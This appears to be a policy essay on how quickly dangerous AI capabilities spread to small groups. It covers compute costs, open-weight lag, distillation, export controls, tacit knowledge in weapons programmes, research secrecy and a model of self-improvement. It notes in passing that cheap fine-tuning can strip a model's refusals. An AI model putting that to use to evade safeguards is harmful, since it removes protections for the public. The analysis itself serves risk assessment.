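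Modifying an open model takes even less computation. At six operations per weight per token, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens of new examples takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One chip could do that much computation in about four hours, although it takes several chips to hold the weights. A run of this size can be enough to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Larger modifications can make the model more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open models whose underlying networks predict text equally well, and found that their scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. Someone with an old set of weights could therefore improve the model considerably without training a new one from scratch, though the companies that achieved those gains had far more than 16 chips.

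Running a model mainly requires enough memory. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Compressed to half a byte each, its weights fill 1.4 terabytes. Ten of Nvidia's H200 chips could just hold them, and 16 would leave memory for the computation. At tens of thousands of dollars each, 16 chips cost roughly half a million dollars, but few users need to buy them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and better chips.

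### How fast the requirement falls

Better algorithms and better training data reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor *f* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C* ÷ *f*^*t* after *t* years. The best current estimate of *f* is about 10, with an 80% probability of a value between 2 and 50, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Sixteen chips would now need five years to reach a capability that requires 10²⁴ FLOP. The next table shows how that time would shrink as the requirement falls.

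| Yearly factor | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 years | 15 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 20 months | 7 months | 10 weeks |
| 10 | 6 months | 18 days | 2 days |
| 50 | 5 weeks | 17 hours | 20 minutes |

The present estimates support few conclusions, as the table shows. Two years from now, a small group might need anywhere from less than a day to more than a year of computing for this capability.

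Many analysts have used a factor of about 3 for the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given AI capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Chip performance per dollar also improves by about 1.3 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the yearly fall in compute at a factor of 2 to 6, citing a study published in 2024. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. This is close to what matters for latecomers, but the result depends on weights that the author chose subjectively, and such trend lines often run through only a handful of models.

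In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained the designs on the collections in different combinations, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these amount to a reduction of about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. This figure is probably too low for a modern model, because the largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP and the experiment left out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has occurred.

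The small scale of that experiment may also matter because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was about six times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP, the paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. If this is right, the yearly factor measured on frontier models overstates what a group with 16 chips would gain. But the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude and doesn't include gains from better data, which small developers can also use.

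All these estimates may already be out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The figures do not show how much of this came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, so nobody can convert them into a new value of *f*. Also, a better method that OpenAI kept secret would not help others until they learned or rediscovered it.

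### How far open models trail the frontier

Most people who want a capable model will never train one, so how long they wait depends on how soon somebody publishes comparable weights. Epoch AI measured this delay for each day from January to late May 2026 by taking the best open-weight model available that day and finding the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model's score must be strictly higher rather than statistically hard to tell apart.

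Epoch warns that its method may understate the gap because developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, and leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* supports the first point. Across 17 benchmarks, it finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. For cyberattack skills, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. A reasonable range for late 2026 is four to ten months, depending on the skill and the test.

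Frontier capabilities take somewhat longer to reach a single consumer machine. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for one gaming card matched frontier performance within a year. Consistent with this, in February 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, scored 145 on Epoch's index, the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship the previous August. At half a byte each, 35 billion weights take up less than 18 gigabytes, which a good gaming card can hold. A small model that matches a large one on benchmarks may still be less accurate on obscure facts, and a single card runs only one or two copies, while a company runs thousands. These limits may not matter to someone who wants advice on one problem, but they would matter to an attacker who wants to probe every hospital network in a country.

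### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer gives the teacher many questions, records its answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. If the developer has the teacher's weights, the student can also learn from the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next word, which carries more information than the word it chose. Distillation saves compute because the student gets worked solutions instead of extracting the same skill from raw text.

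An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer weights, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That figure excludes the compute for BERT itself, which had to be trained first. For a frontier model, even 3% is a lot of compute. For Grok 4 it would be 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 1,200 chip-years, which would take 16 chips 74 years. A small group would do better to take a capable open model and train it further on a stronger model's answers in one field, which might fit within the 10²² FLOP that 16 chips can do in 18 days.

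Distillation weakens the protection a company gets from keeping its weights secret, because customers can train a student model on the outputs they receive. The company can limit each account's queries, hide the model's intermediate reasoning, and close accounts that seem to be harvesting answers, but it cannot stop providing outputs without giving up its business. It has the most control over abilities it refuses to sell. If its model never explains how to alter a virus, the student model has no such explanations to copy, although it may still pick up general skill in biology from harmless answers.

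### The firms and states that control the chips

The supply of new chips is far more concentrated than their use. TSMC in Taiwan dominates manufacturing of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, as AI Frontiers points out. Nvidia leads in chip design, although Google's own chips have become a large second source. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are that OpenAI used computing power equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) used the equivalent of about 600,000, with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta in between.

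The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China since 2022. One way to see the effect is to compare single sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a data centre in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and inferred the probable chips inside from Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

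That 7% compares two sites rather than two countries and is easy to overinterpret. By the arithmetic above, 81,000 H100s could repeat the Grok 4 run in about six months and the Kimi K2.5 run in two days, if they were used for nothing else and Huawei's chips reached the same 40%. Export controls have left China's developers with far less capacity for experiments and fewer chips for serving users, but a state willing to devote its best site to frontier-scale training could still do it.

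China's own industry is unlikely to close the gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is slower. Huawei's main bottleneck is currently high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

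Buying or renting foreign chips makes a bigger difference. Chinese customers will have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s in foreign data centres in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press report citing the South China Morning Post. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of the site in Inner Mongolia, and none of those chips has to cross China's border. Export policy can also allow chips into China directly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

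None of these controls was designed to stop small buyers. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is one part in 20,000 of the world's stock, and 16 H100s are less than one part in a million. Chip monitoring also has difficulty catching small buyers, since its threshold has to fall as algorithms improve.

### How long the delay lasts, and for whom

If a dangerous ability first appeared in a closed model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, a well-funded company a few months behind the frontier would probably have it four to ten months later. If that company published its model's weights, anyone able to rent two servers would have the ability the same day, and the owner of a gaming computer would have it perhaps a year after it first appeared.

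A group that had to train its own model from scratch would wait much longer. The compute requirement would have to fall 500-fold before 1,000 chips could train the model in a month, and 50,000-fold before 16 chips could train it in 18 days. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, those reductions would take 2.7 and 4.7 years. They would take nearly six and nearly ten years if it falls threefold a year, and 1.6 and 2.8 years if it falls 50-fold a year. Distillation would shorten all of these waits. If the most useful algorithms work only at large scale, the 16-chip group would wait longer.

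The newest AI abilities require a hundred thousand chips or a published copy of someone else's work, so it is misleading to say that dangerous AI needs only chips, knowledge and skill. That claim becomes more accurate as an ability ages. If a model can help someone make a pathogen in 2027, a cheap model that gives the same help in 2029 is just as dangerous unless defences have improved. Defenders have a head start of four to ten months, which is less time than even the first Covid-19 vaccines took but may be ample for a software flaw that a company can repair in a week.

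Misuse can spread as fast as model weights are copied. The risk of losing control depends more on the number of separately trained frontier systems, which grows slowly because each one needs a large cluster. However, modifying existing models takes little compute and adds variants that nobody has tested.

The short delays for small groups also depend on a few companies, many of them Chinese, continuing to publish their best weights. If those companies stopped, and nobody stole the weights, a group with 16 chips would wait years instead of months for any new ability. Tighter export controls would do much less to slow such a group directly, since it can rent all the chips it needs.

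## How far published research takes a newcomer, and what secrecy has achieved

A group that can rent enough chips still has to know how to use them. Researchers have published thousands of papers on training AI models, many with code, but a paper leaves out much of what its writers learned by trial and error. Governments worried about the same gap in the 1960s, when a physicist could already learn a great deal about nuclear weapons from published work. One American laboratory ran an experiment to find out how far that reading would take a newcomer.

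### A bomb designed in the library

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown number of countries that might get the bomb next. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified records, the physicists could use only unclassified literature and technical support. They had to communicate with their supervisors in writing, because a supervisor's facial expression could reveal that an idea was wrong.

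They picked the harder of the two 1945 designs, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and finished after about three person-years of work. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

The historian Wellerstein (2012) argued in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the public had no good evidence of this success, because censors had removed the pages that would settle the matter. In the surviving fragments, two reviewers wrote that Livermore's own calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures, and that the predicted size of the explosion did not deserve confidence. The records that the National Security Archive published in 2025 are more favourable. Frank told officials at the later briefings that the experiment had succeeded,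 and a State Department notice called the design workable. However, both statements come from people who ran the experiment or arranged briefings on it, and nobody ever built the device. The evidence suggests that it would probably have exploded, with unknown force.

Even a perfect design would have cost less than producing the plutonium. A Livermore estimate put the cost of the production facilities at about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The three designers were also more capable than most readers of the published research. Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They also had an advantage over the scientists who built the first bomb, because they knew that it could be done.

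### Skill that stays with people

The wartime physicists had expected the design to be easy. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi of their own research, recounts that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because its task was too simple. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In the research itself, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from the weapons' history and their designers' recollections that tacit knowledge was crucial. If design work stopped and the designers had no successors, they argued, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb.

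The Soviet bomb is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it seems. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the device that the Americans were about to test. Soviet scientists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support, and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. But the Soviet Union also had to create a plutonium industry in a country that the war had ruined. Its first production reactor started only in June 1948, so even better designers would have had to wait for plutonium.

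*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, gives a cleaner example. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. The designers were trying new ideas and materials, whereas the Nth Country physicists stayed close to a 1945 design. This may be why a few beginners seem to have done better on paper than a whole laboratory did in its first tests.

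Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. This barrier also weakens over time. When biologists began using the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

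Biological weapons seem to demand more of this skill than chemical ones. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) described the Japanese cult as the only group until then to have tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. It failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Its chemists were more successful, and their nerve gas killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

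The need to hide makes the problem worse. Ouagrham-Gormley found in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that secrecy restricts the flow of knowledge within a covert programme, so its members learn less from one another. Aum is only one case, and its rigid hierarchy probably contributed to its failure, so it cannot show how hard the task is for everyone. Still, the published literature was not enough for Aum, and most terrorists have far fewer advantages.

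### Outside teams and frontier AI methods

AI research has tacit knowledge too. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, its attempt to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3, along with the engineers' logbook. Over two months, they had restarted the training run by hand at least 35 times and cycled through more than 100 machines because of hardware failures. They also had to adjust settings mid-run when training became unstable. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had given little guidance on any of this. Meta was rich and had published methods to work from, but its model came close to matching GPT-3 only two years after the original appeared, doing about as well on some tests and worse on others.

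A small team can reproduce a published idea much faster than it can reproduce a frontier model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights and training method of R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Within days a doctoral student at Berkeley and his colleagues had used the central idea to teach a small open model to solve number puzzles, with about $30 of computing. They confirmed that the method worked, but their model was good at only one kind of puzzle.

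PaperBench, a test OpenAI released in April 2025, gives a rough measure of what papers leave out. Participants had to reproduce recent machine-learning papers without the original code. The best AI agent earned 21% of the marks, but agents have improved so much since then that this score is now mainly of historical interest. On a few of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in the field earned 41% after 48 hours of work, which suggests that a skilled reader who has only the paper gets less than half of it working in that time.

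### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

Details omitted from papers are easier to recover in AI research than in a laboratory science. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), which concerns automatic reproduction of AI papers, counts as tacit any decision that a reader cannot determine from the paper alone. A reader can find some of these decisions in the code of related papers and infer others, such as the usual way of preparing data, by comparing many programs from the same field. The rest become clear only from running the code and observing the results. An AI agent can do all of this without physical work, and it can run a small experiment hundreds of times.

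Much less of what agents need to know is published in fields where experiments are physical. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) takes its examples from battery materials. Researchers in that field know which published recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products, which measurements reflect the shape of the sample instead of the material, and which candidates several groups have tried and dropped. Little of this is published, so a model cannot learn it by reading more papers. In George Mason University's (2024) summary, Ouagrham-Gormley similarly held that AI would not remove the barrier to biological weapons, because new tools require new expertise.

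That argument assumes that tacit knowledge stays with the expert, and AI may be changing this. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can study experts' decisions, explain the unstated reasoning behind them and pass it on to novices. This requires records of experts at work. Software companies have many such records, but a would-be poisoner has no access to a weapons laboratory's notebooks. Novices may also not need an expert's full skill if a model can suggest what went wrong from a photograph of a failed experiment. Only trials with real people can show how much this helps.

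For AI, the remaining barrier is mostly scale. Someone can learn to train a small model by doing it repeatedly on 16 chips. But many of the faults that Meta's engineers encountered appear only when hundreds or thousands of chips run together for weeks, so a team without a large cluster cannot practise dealing with them. At the frontier, gaining tacit knowledge therefore depends partly on having the chips, though someone who downloads a finished model avoids both obstacles.

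### Szilard's campaign and the spies at Los Alamos

If reading takes an able team most of the way to a design, keeping results out of print might help. Leo Szilard tried this in early 1939, within weeks of the news that the uranium nucleus could split. He asked physicists to withhold their measurements of whether splitting nuclei release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was doing the same work, refused and published that spring. The Americans then published too, so one refusal had ended the arrangement, as Yudkowsky's account of unanimous strategies would predict.

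Szilard had more success in keeping research secret once the war had begun. In 1940 Fermi held back his finding that graphite, a fairly cheap material, would work in a reactor, and American journals began sending papers on fission to a committee that could ask for a delay in publication. German physicists also measured graphite, got a discouraging result and chose heavy water, which was much scarcer. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the German government never put enough resources into a bomb.

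Secrecy also aroused suspicion. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, Soviet intelligence had already learned of the Western research in September 1941. Fuchs later supplied the design from inside Los Alamos.

Hatz reports three judgements of this history. Katja Grace, in a 2015 report for the AI safety institute MIRI, found that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best, though his efforts probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Toby Ord, who is more sceptical, argued in 2022 that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas in AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. He therefore rejects plans that leave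 safety research until just before someone builds powerful AI, because the leader would have too little time for it. Zaidi and Dafoe argued in 2021 that secrecy can do harm by damaging an organisation's deliberations and the trust that rivals need to cooperate.

These judgements are partly compatible, since Grace examines what a few scientists achieved voluntarily and Ord examines a government project. Ord's argument is weakest where he infers that rivals will be close behind once ideas leak. Soviet scientists had the American design before the first American test, yet they took four more years to build a bomb, largely because they lacked plutonium. An AI developer might similarly keep its lead after its ideas leak if its rivals are short of chips. Theft of the model weights would be much worse than anything Fuchs did, because the thief would have the finished product.

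### Information that is secret from birth

Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from public sources. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". The Nth Country physicists needed security clearances because any design they produced would be secret at once. Censors have since withheld even the list of public works the physicists consulted.

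A court considered the doctrine in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* about the principle behind the hydrogen bomb, using public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued, and in March a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. In September a small newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, another amateur, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the doctrine was constitutional.

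The government kept the article secret for about six months, but the attempt drew worldwide attention to an article that few people would otherwise have read. By suing, the government also signalled that Morland had got something right. There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. That may be because the material and the engineering are much harder to obtain than the idea, in which case we can learn little from the episode about a technology that someone could build with little more than the idea.

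### The influenza papers

Biologists faced a harder version of the problem in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Both teams submitted papers to leading journals. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

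Supporters of publication said that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that other scientists needed them to check the results. Opponents feared that someone would copy the experiment, or that more laboratories would take it up and one would have an accident. A compromise would have given the full methods only to people with a good reason to see them, but nobody could set up such a system quickly or say who would run it. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. The advisory board then examined revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

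The board stepped in after the work was finished, when hundreds of people had probably seen or heard some of it. Its only choices were to publish, delay or attempt an awkward partial release. Funders and laboratories can decide before anyone does the experiment, and since then oversight of this research has concentrated on that stage.

### What AI developers stopped publishing

AI researchers inherited a habit of publishing almost everything, but in February 2019 OpenAI tried withholding a model. It announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and released only the smallest version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

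A student in Munich tried to reproduce the full GPT-2 model that summer, before its release, but ended up with a much weaker one. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released a version of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. Withholding the model therefore delayed a determined outsider by about six months. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode tested how such a delay might work but did not show that this one was needed.

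Leading companies have since withheld methods as well as weights, for commercial reasons at least as much as for safety. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some strategically valuable papers by six months.

Secrecy has slowed rivals less than the companies might have hoped. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model that reasons at length, without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published a training method. OpenAI said DeepSeek might have trained on answers from OpenAI's models, so the discovery may not have been purely independent, but everyone else could still use the published method. Like Szilard in 1939, the companies can keep their own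 results out of print but can't stop a capable laboratory abroad from publishing equivalent ones.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The dispute over secrecy became urgent when AI models began to find weaknesses in encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the findings to the American government, restricted access to them, and decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

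It is less clear what the government asked for in return. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause this work, and that it was uncertain whether all of them did. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research. According to the article, at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told the government that they had not broken widely used encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, disputed the reports of a pause. The companies' statement does not mention a pause.

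The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) supports delaying the publication of details when defenders need time to respond. She opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of companies, and because people have reason to trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and AI companies have an interest in continuing their work, but the history of cryptography gives her argument some support. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented an encryption method now used across the internet. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT reinvented it and published it in 1977.

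Secrets in cryptography can last longer. IBM researchers found a powerful general attack on ciphers in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request, and outsiders did not publish it until about 1990. The 2026 findings will probably not stay secret for sixteen years, because two companies made such discoveries independently within a short period, and published models trail the best released ones by four to ten months. Allowing for the extra time before a company releases a new model, others could have comparable tools sometime in 2027, although an actual attack might still need more computing power than a small group can afford.

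Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to finish the critical ones sooner. Most organisations will be slower. The public warning also lets every capable rival know that there is something to find. The Nth Country physicists had the same advantage over the builders of the first bomb. The companies and the government could hardly have avoided this, because few organisations would replace their encryption in a hurry without being told why.

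### What secrecy costs

Withholding a result also keeps it from people who might find a mistake in it. Anthropic published findings on a different family of ciphers on 30 November, so Goldwasser could assess them. She judged that the new attack would need astronomically large quantum computers to threaten systems now in use. Outside cryptographers cannot assess the secret findings, so the public has to rely on the companies and the government when they say there is no immediate threat. VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, outsiders cannot tell whether those decisions were sound.

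Rivals tend to assume the worst about what they can't see. Zaidi and Dafoe count excessive secrecy among the reasons support for international control of atomic energy faded after 1945. A Chinese official who reads that American companies have secret ways to attack encryption, and have shared them with the agency that breaks codes, has little reason to believe the purpose is defensive. Publishing everything immediately would arm attackers before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. The companies could instead set a date for releasing the details, as people who find software flaws often do, and let a few foreign cryptographers check the work before then.

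Secrecy can also slow the defence it is meant to help. IBM had strengthened its own cipher against the attack that it and the NSA kept secret, but cryptographers elsewhere went on producing ciphers that the attack could break. The danger is smaller this time because organisations can already adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing what is wrong with their old encryption. But a health ministry preparing for a new virus would need to know much more about it.

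## What self-improvement adds, and the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction

A group with 16 rented chips and published papers cannot train a frontier model. Whether it could still end up with a dangerous model depends partly on whether self-improving AI can turn a small start into a large capability. The best-known analogy for how that might happen is the first nuclear reactor, where adding one more layer of material turned a reaction that would fade into one that kept growing.

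### Fermi's pile

In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape, and others split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, every chain of fissions dies out. If it is above 1, the number of fissions grows until something stops it.

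Fermi had calculated that the pile's *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, his team pulled out the last neutron-absorbing control rod in steps. The neutron count rose and levelled off after each step until the last, when it kept climbing. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) reports that *k* was then 1.0006, that the intensity doubled every two minutes, and that Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes.

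The levelling off is what a pile just below the threshold should do. Stray neutrons keep starting new chains, and an average chain contains 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) fissions, which is about 1,667 when *k* is 0.9994. At 1.0006 the sum has no limit. The number of fissions doubles after *n* generations, where *k*^*n* = 2, so

*n* = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,156.

How long that takes depends on the length of a generation. In graphite, a neutron typically causes the next fission in about a thousandth of a second, which would make the doubling time just over a second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge an average of about 13 seconds after the fission, as the fragments decay. These delayed neutrons raise the average generation to nearly a tenth of a second and the doubling time to about 100 seconds. The reported two minutes would imply a *k* closer to 1.0005, a difference that rounding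 could explain.

Fermi could stop the pile by hand because some of the neutrons were delayed. Above a *k* of about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons would have sustained the reaction by themselves, and it would have grown too fast for anyone to move a rod in time. In the metal of a bomb, where a generation lasts about ten billionths of a second, even a *k* of 1.0006 would double the reaction rate every 12 microseconds.

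Yudkowsky concluded that a perfectly regular process can have a sharp threshold. Someone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have endangered a good part of Chicago. He called the analogy to AI inexact, mainly because neutrons repeat the same event, whereas nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so each round of self-improvement needs a new idea. He thought one could still ask how many further improvements an average improvement triggers. A reader replied that Fermi could use a tested theory to predict which layer would matter, and that AI researchers have no such theory.

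### From neutrons to capability

A nuclear pile also has two variables, while the simplest models of self-improvement have one. The fuel and its arrangement set the multiplication factor *k*, which changes little as the neutrons multiply. The number of neutrons therefore grows at a steady rate in a pile above the threshold, and firing more neutrons into a pile below the threshold won't push it over. In self-improvement, AI capability grows and also sets the speed of its own growth. Fire may be a closer comparison, since a spark goes out unless enough heat has built up to keep the fuel burning.

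Growth of this kind need not be steady. Economists often describe it with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*.

Here *A* is the level of capability and the left side is the speed at which it rises. The constant *k* sets the pace and is unrelated to the *k* of a reactor. The exponent *r* expresses how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *kA*^(*r* − 1). As *A* increases, this rate falls if *r* is below 1, stays constant if *r* is 1, and rises if *r* is above 1.

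To solve the equation, collect the *A* terms on one side and integrate, starting from *A* = 1. The result is *A* = [1 + (1 − *r*)*kt*]^(1/(1 − *r*)), or *A* = e^(*kt*) when *r* is 1. With *k* at 0.5 a year, the three regimes look like this:

| Exponent | Formula | 1 year | 5 years | 9 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.8 | (1 + 0.1*t*)^5 | 1.61 | 7.6 | 25 | 32 |
| *r* = 1 | e^(0.5*t*) | 1.65 | 12 | 90 | 148 |
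| *r* = 1.2 | (1 − 0.1*t*)^(−5) | 1.69 | 32 | 100,000 | no finite value |

When *r* is 1.2, the first doubling takes about 15 months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. The curve has a vertical asymptote at ten years, which mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone who uses such equations expects infinite capability. The equation must stop describing reality by that date, though it may describe a long and steep climb before it does.

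The one-year figures differ by only about 5%, which is well within the error of any existing measure of AI capability. A year of data would therefore not be enough to distinguish a process that is slowing down from one that is heading for explosive growth.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose doubts about keeping AI ideas secret Hatz reported, traces the exponent to two familiar features of research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones, in which

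d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*).

*L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* measures how productive each researcher is. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and reflects duplicated effort. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time increases their output by only 41%. The exponent *β* is positive and reflects ideas getting harder to find. If *β* is 0.3, each doubling of *A* cuts the proportional progress from a given amount of labour by 19%.

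With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*. This is below 1, so growth slows. Now suppose that AI can do the research as well as people, and let *A* measure how much AI labour each chip provides. Total labour is then *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the computing power devoted to research. Substituting this gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*),

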